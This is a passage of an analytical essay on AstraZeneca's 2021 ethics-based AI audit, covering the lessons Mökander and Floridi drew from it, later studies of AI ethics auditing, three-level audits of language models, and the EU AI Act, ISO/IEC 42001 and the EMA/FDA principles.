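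A company that already has such a system would pay much less. European Commission staff gave this as their reason for leaving the cost out of the official impact assessment, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). AstraZeneca's auditors were partly checking how well its existing quality procedures covered AI, so the closest EU equivalent to their work would be assessing a company's quality management rather than certifying a single product.

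### What AstraZeneca did not publish

The auditors' findings and the number of projects they reviewed are not public. Without the number of projects, the 2,000 hours are hard to interpret. Staff could have spent up to 400 hours on each of five in-depth reviews, but only up to 50 on each of 40.

The fee is also secret. Mökander used "audit fee" as one of his codes for sorting the notes, so the subject evidently came up, but the thesis gives no sum. Without that figure, another company cannot work out what a similar audit would cost.

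There is no public record of AstraZeneca changing, delaying or withdrawing an AI system because of the audit. Mökander writes in his thesis that the company struggled to "act on the results", but gives no example. The auditors' recommendations may have been too expensive or too vague, or the business areas may have disagreed with them.

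## The lessons published in 2022 and the evidence since

AstraZeneca kept the auditors' findings confidential, but the researchers who observed the process drew lessons for other companies. The case study's main lesson is that a large company attempting an ethics-based audit mostly faces familiar problems of corporate governance. According to Mökander and Floridi, the hard parts are agreeing on which systems the rules cover, keeping standards consistent across business areas that run independently, explaining the rules to staff, and measuring the results. A company would face much the same problems with a new policy on bribery or pollution.

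Mökander and Floridi admit that this "will not come as a surprise to management scholars". But earlier research had mostly used law and philosophy to explain why companies need such audits, or computer science and engineering to specify how to conduct them. They thought that management scholars should be involved too.

### Technical problems had little chance to appear

The thesis fits what Mökander saw at AstraZeneca, but the audit included no technical tests, so it was unlikely to expose many technical difficulties. If the auditors had tried to measure whether the trial software treated older patients worse, they might have found that some records lacked the patients' ages, or that nobody could rerun the version of the software used in an earlier trial. An auditor who only asks whether the team tested for bias can finish the audit without discovering either problem.

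The case study is therefore good evidence that governance problems are serious, but weak evidence that they are more serious than technical ones.

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people who coordinated or conducted reviews of how organisations handle AI ethics. The interviewees came from 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations reviewed clients, and the other five reviewed themselves. Nine of the 23 audited particular algorithms, and some of them also audited governance.

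Many of the interviewees' difficulties resembled those at AstraZeneca. Departments had competing priorities, teams worked on the same issue without talking to one another, and auditors struggled to find the right person to answer their questions. But the interviewees also complained of poor data, missing records of which data had gone into each model, and a lack of standard tests for even common problems such as algorithmic bias. The most common complaint was uncertainty about regulation and the resulting lack of proven methods.

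These interviews support Mökander and Floridi's claim about governance, since governance problems clearly arise well beyond AstraZeneca, but they do not support the idea that auditors already have adequate tools. Governance and technical problems also overlap. For example, a company's failure to keep a list of its models is a governance problem, but it also prevents anyone from testing them all.

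The study appeared in December 2024, but its interviews took place between April and August 2022, around the time the case study came out. They describe auditing before ChatGPT, and some of the missing tests may exist by now.

### Who takes part and who sees the results

The interviewees mostly dealt with data scientists, engineers, executives, and specialists in risk or law. Few had sought out members of the public or vulnerable groups. AstraZeneca's auditors likewise interviewed key decision-makers, and Mökander and Floridi mention no interviews with patients. Someone taking part in a clinical trial might raise questions that the company's experts had overlooked, such as how to object to a decision that software helped make.

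Schiff and colleagues also asked how auditors knew whether an audit had succeeded. Many had no specific measure, and some were intrigued by the question because they had not thought it through. Others pointed to a model that was more accurate or treated different groups more equally. One said that success starts "when the recommendations are being implemented", which seems a better test than completing a report. By that standard, outsiders can't tell whether AstraZeneca's audit succeeded.

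Almost every audit produced a technical report, but nearly all the reports were for internal readers. AstraZeneca's secrecy about its results was therefore normal, and by giving a researcher access, the company revealed more about the audit process than most companies do.

Schiff and colleagues judge that most external AI ethics audits did not yet meet the usual standards of independence and openness, partly because the same people often worked as both auditors and consultants. They see this as a stage in a new field's development rather than a failure. That is a generous reading, because clients who get useful private advice have little reason to pay for a more independent audit with public results. The sample also consisted of people working in the private sector, so it provides little evidence about journalists and campaign groups, who audit AI systems in order to publish what they find.

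### Advice for other companies

In the Frontiers paper, Mökander and colleagues turned AstraZeneca's experience into four recommendations:

- Build on existing policies and structures. A company can update the steps its software developers already follow, so that staff do not see AI governance as duplicate work.
- Use practical terms. Staff need a way to recognise systems that require extra controls more than they need an abstract definition of AI.
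- Manage risk in both development and procurement. The company should look for gaps in its current processes and fill them with ethical criteria.
- Train staff and manage the change. This requires support from senior executives, suitable incentives, and ways for employees to raise problems without fear of blame. Teams should also share tools such as testing protocols.

All four recommendations are sensible and fairly cheap. But AstraZeneca followed versions of all of them at once, and the researchers had no comparison company, so we can't tell from this case which recommendation matters most or whether a company that ignored one would do worse.

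The first recommendation also carries a risk, because old procedures can have blind spots. Suppose a company reviews software only once, before release. Adding a question about fairness to the review form will not catch a model that becomes unfair six months later. The company has to add a later check, even if employees complain about the extra step.

### Putting the principles into contracts

The auditors found that nobody at AstraZeneca could see how some suppliers had trained their systems. Mökander and Floridi therefore advise companies to apply the same requirements to every AI system they use, whether they built it or bought it. Companies could then not avoid the rules by outsourcing a risky project, which should discourage ethics dumping.

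Their remedy is for the company to make consistency with its AI policies a criterion for choosing suppliers and to require it in contracts with research partners. For example, a contract could require a supplier to explain where its training data came from, report error rates for different patient groups, and let an auditor test the software.

This is probably the most useful recommendation in either paper, but it depends on bargaining power. A start-up that needs AstraZeneca as a customer may agree to all these terms, while a large software company selling the same product to thousands of businesses may refuse. Existing contracts would not change until someone renegotiated them. Privacy law may also prevent a supplier from sharing patients' records, and the right to test the software would then be more useful than a right to see the data.

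### Should every part of the company face the same audit?

The two 2022 papers differ on what to standardise. Both distinguish compliance assurance (checking against fixed laws and rules) from risk assurance (asking open-ended questions about how a system works or how people manage risk). Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same compliance checks across all business areas but adapting risk assurance to how each area understands risk.

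In the Frontiers paper, published about five months later, Mökander and colleagues are more doubtful about uniform compliance audits. They say that laws vary between countries and industries, so it is not always practical to check a whole multinational against the same requirements. They would instead put every part of the company through a harmonised risk audit, because it leaves managers room to justify their own arrangements. The two papers do not flatly contradict each other, since Mökander and colleagues still say that risk assurance can be adapted locally, but a manager who read both would struggle to know which audit to make uniform.

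One way to reconcile them is for auditors to ask every team the same questions, such as how its software might harm a patient, who would notice, and who could switch it off. A research team in Sweden and a sales team in Brazil would give different answers and follow different laws, but the auditors could still compare how carefully each had thought about the problem.

This would also avoid a drawback of the case study's approach. If auditors adapt their questions to Commercial's financial and contractual view of risk, they may never ask about patients, and the audit will reinforce the narrow view it should have challenged.

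The Frontiers paper's objection to uniform compliance audits is less relevant to AstraZeneca's audit. The standard for that audit was a set of company-wide principles, so the auditors could check every business area against them despite differences between national laws.

### How far the lessons apply elsewhere

Mökander and Floridi describe their findings as "context-specific knowledge", but they also call AstraZeneca's efforts "highly representative" of large firms that have adopted AI ethics principles, such as Google, Microsoft, IBM and BMW. Similar principles are a weak basis for the comparison. Google builds much of its own AI and employs thousands of people who could test it, so it may have less trouble than AstraZeneca with suppliers and more with checking models that change quickly.

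In the Frontiers paper, Mökander and colleagues write that drug companies are well placed to lead on AI governance because they have long handled sensitive data and have always depended on both law and public trust. The industry also spends more than $200 billion a year on research and development, which gives it a strong incentive to avoid regulatory trouble. If this is right, the advice to build on existing structures will be easiest to follow in the industry it came from, which is a stronger reason for caution about applying it elsewhere. AstraZeneca could extend the structures it had, but some companies would have to create them. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits" because they did not yet have any governance of AI.

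Other drug companies have made similar choices. The Danish company Novo Nordisk says it has expanded its global data protection programme to cover data and AI ethics, with policies, training, monitoring and audits. The Swiss company Novartis updated its code of ethics in 2024, then introduced a policy on data and technology that includes an AI handbook, much like AstraZeneca's Playbook. These are the companies' own descriptions, so they show that the approach is popular in the industry but not that it works.

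The difficulties probably apply to more companies than the remedies do. Any large company with independent divisions, in any industry, is likely to have disagreements about which systems its rules cover.

### Audits at three levels

In 2023 Mökander returned to the limits of process audits, this time with large language models in mind. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One company trains such a model on a vast amount of text, and others then adapt it for purposes that the developer may not have foreseen. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, argued that auditors therefore need to work at three levels and pass their results between them:

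- A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including its procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities. The auditors also create a record of how the company designed, trained and tested the model. They need access to its staff, documents and facilities.
- A model audit tests the model after its initial training but before release. The suggested tests cover how well it performs, how it copes with unexpected input, whether people can extract private training data from it, and how truthful it is.
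- An application audit examines a product that uses the model. Auditors check that its purpose is legal, ethical and consistent with the developer's intended uses, then study its effects on people both before and after launch.

Suppose AstraZeneca bought a language model to sort reports of adverse events. A governance audit of the developer might show that the training data included few medical texts in Japanese. A model audit could measure whether the model performed worse in Japanese than in English, and an application audit could check whether the model missed serious reports from Japan. AstraZeneca might still not see the training data, but an independent auditor would have seen it.

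This largely answers the objection that AstraZeneca's audit never examined the AI itself. However, the proposal requires governance audits only of the companies that develop language models. Mökander and colleagues considered including the companies that build products on them, but thought this would be difficult because there are so many. If AstraZeneca bought the model, it would therefore not need the kind of audit it chose to undergo in 2021. An application audit would partly overlap with a governance audit, since auditors would check whether the company had plans for monitoring the product and handling failures.

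The 2023 article also complicates the thesis of the case study, because good measures seem to matter about as much as good management once auditors have to examine models. Mökander and colleagues say that many suitable tools already exist and mainly need to be combined, but they call the difficulty of measuring qualities such as robustness and truthfulness a "bottleneck" for auditing. One test they discuss, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but a high score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

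The article proposes a plan but does not try it at a real company. It also leaves open who should do the auditing. The options include a government agency, an industry body, a non-profit, and a private firm that the audited company chooses and pays, as AstraZeneca did. Hiring a private firm is the easiest to arrange, but an auditor who hopes for more work from a client has a reason to be lenient.

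### AstraZeneca since the audit

In more recent statements, AstraZeneca describes its aim to use AI more widely and approve it faster. In CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca’s AI Strategy* (2025), the company's chief data officer, Brian Dummann, described an "AI Accelerator" that brings together technology, legal, compliance and governance staff to review new tools and uses. It is meant to shorten processes from weeks or months to hours or days.

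Separate groups previously handled privacy, security and AI governance. Dummann wants a single assessment to cover several of these areas and show where a project needs further review. This closely matches the 2022 advice against duplicate controls, though Dummann does not give the audit as the reason.

The company is also putting "a lot more decision-making in the hands of our employees", while expert teams concentrate on high-risk uses. Training therefore matters more than it did in 2021, when parts of the company had not heard of the compliance document, because the experts may never see a system that an employee wrongly classes as low-risk. IMD, a Swiss business school, reports that AstraZeneca has launched a company-wide training programme with an accreditation in generative AI. Evidence that employees can sort real projects into the right risk tiers would be a better sign of success.

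AstraZeneca's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists several AI risks. Systems might amplify discrimination, malfunction, produce results that are hard to explain, or harm people directly. The company expects these risks to become more significant as it uses AI in sensitive areas such as clinical trials and medical decisions, and it acknowledges commercial pressure to adopt the technology. It also warns that its staff or outside suppliers may break AI laws despite its precautions. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the list is not evidence that any of these things have happened.

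AstraZeneca is still recruiting people to run its AI governance. In a job advertisement from May, *AI Governance & Enablement Director* (2026), the company asks for someone who understands model risks and can apply governance in a way that "enables innovation". In an undated advertisement, *Senior Director, AI Governance*, it seeks someone to direct its strategy for R&D and build a network of experts there. So the company still wants central coordination, even as it gives employees more freedom to decide.

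Neither Dummann's interview nor the annual report's account of data and AI risks mentions a second audit against the ethics principles. The company could have conducted one privately, since it doesn't have to announce a voluntary audit.

### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, which cover both procedures and the systems themselves. For most types of high-risk system, the provider can carry out the assessment itself by checking its own quality management and the system's technical documentation, which must include test results. AI in products that already need outside review, such as many medical devices, generally needs an outside assessor as well. The duties for high-risk systems begin in stages, from August 2026 at the earliest.

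AstraZeneca's voluntary audit was stricter than the law in using an outside auditor, since the law would often accept a self-assessment. But it was much weaker overall on testing, because it didn't require test results for each system.

The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development, which probably covers many of AstraZeneca's drug discovery tools. Mökander and Floridi had expected most AI systems to fall outside the high-risk rules, and argued that this left room for ethical checks beyond the law. That argument still holds for a company whose core business is research.

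The closest equivalent to AstraZeneca's audit is ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for managing AI, including risk assessments, impact assessments and regular internal audits. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. The certificate applies to the management system and does not show that a particular model is accurate or fair, so employees could reasonably question what it has to do with AI, as they could with AstraZeneca's audit.

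In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration published joint principles for using AI in drug development. The principles are relevant to both procedures and systems, though they do not require an audit. They call for validation and oversight in proportion to a model's risk in its particular use, and for detailed, traceable and verifiable records of where the data came from and how it was processed. AstraZeneca could not have produced such records for some of the systems it was buying in 2021. It now has a regulatory as well as an ethical reason to demand them from its suppliers.
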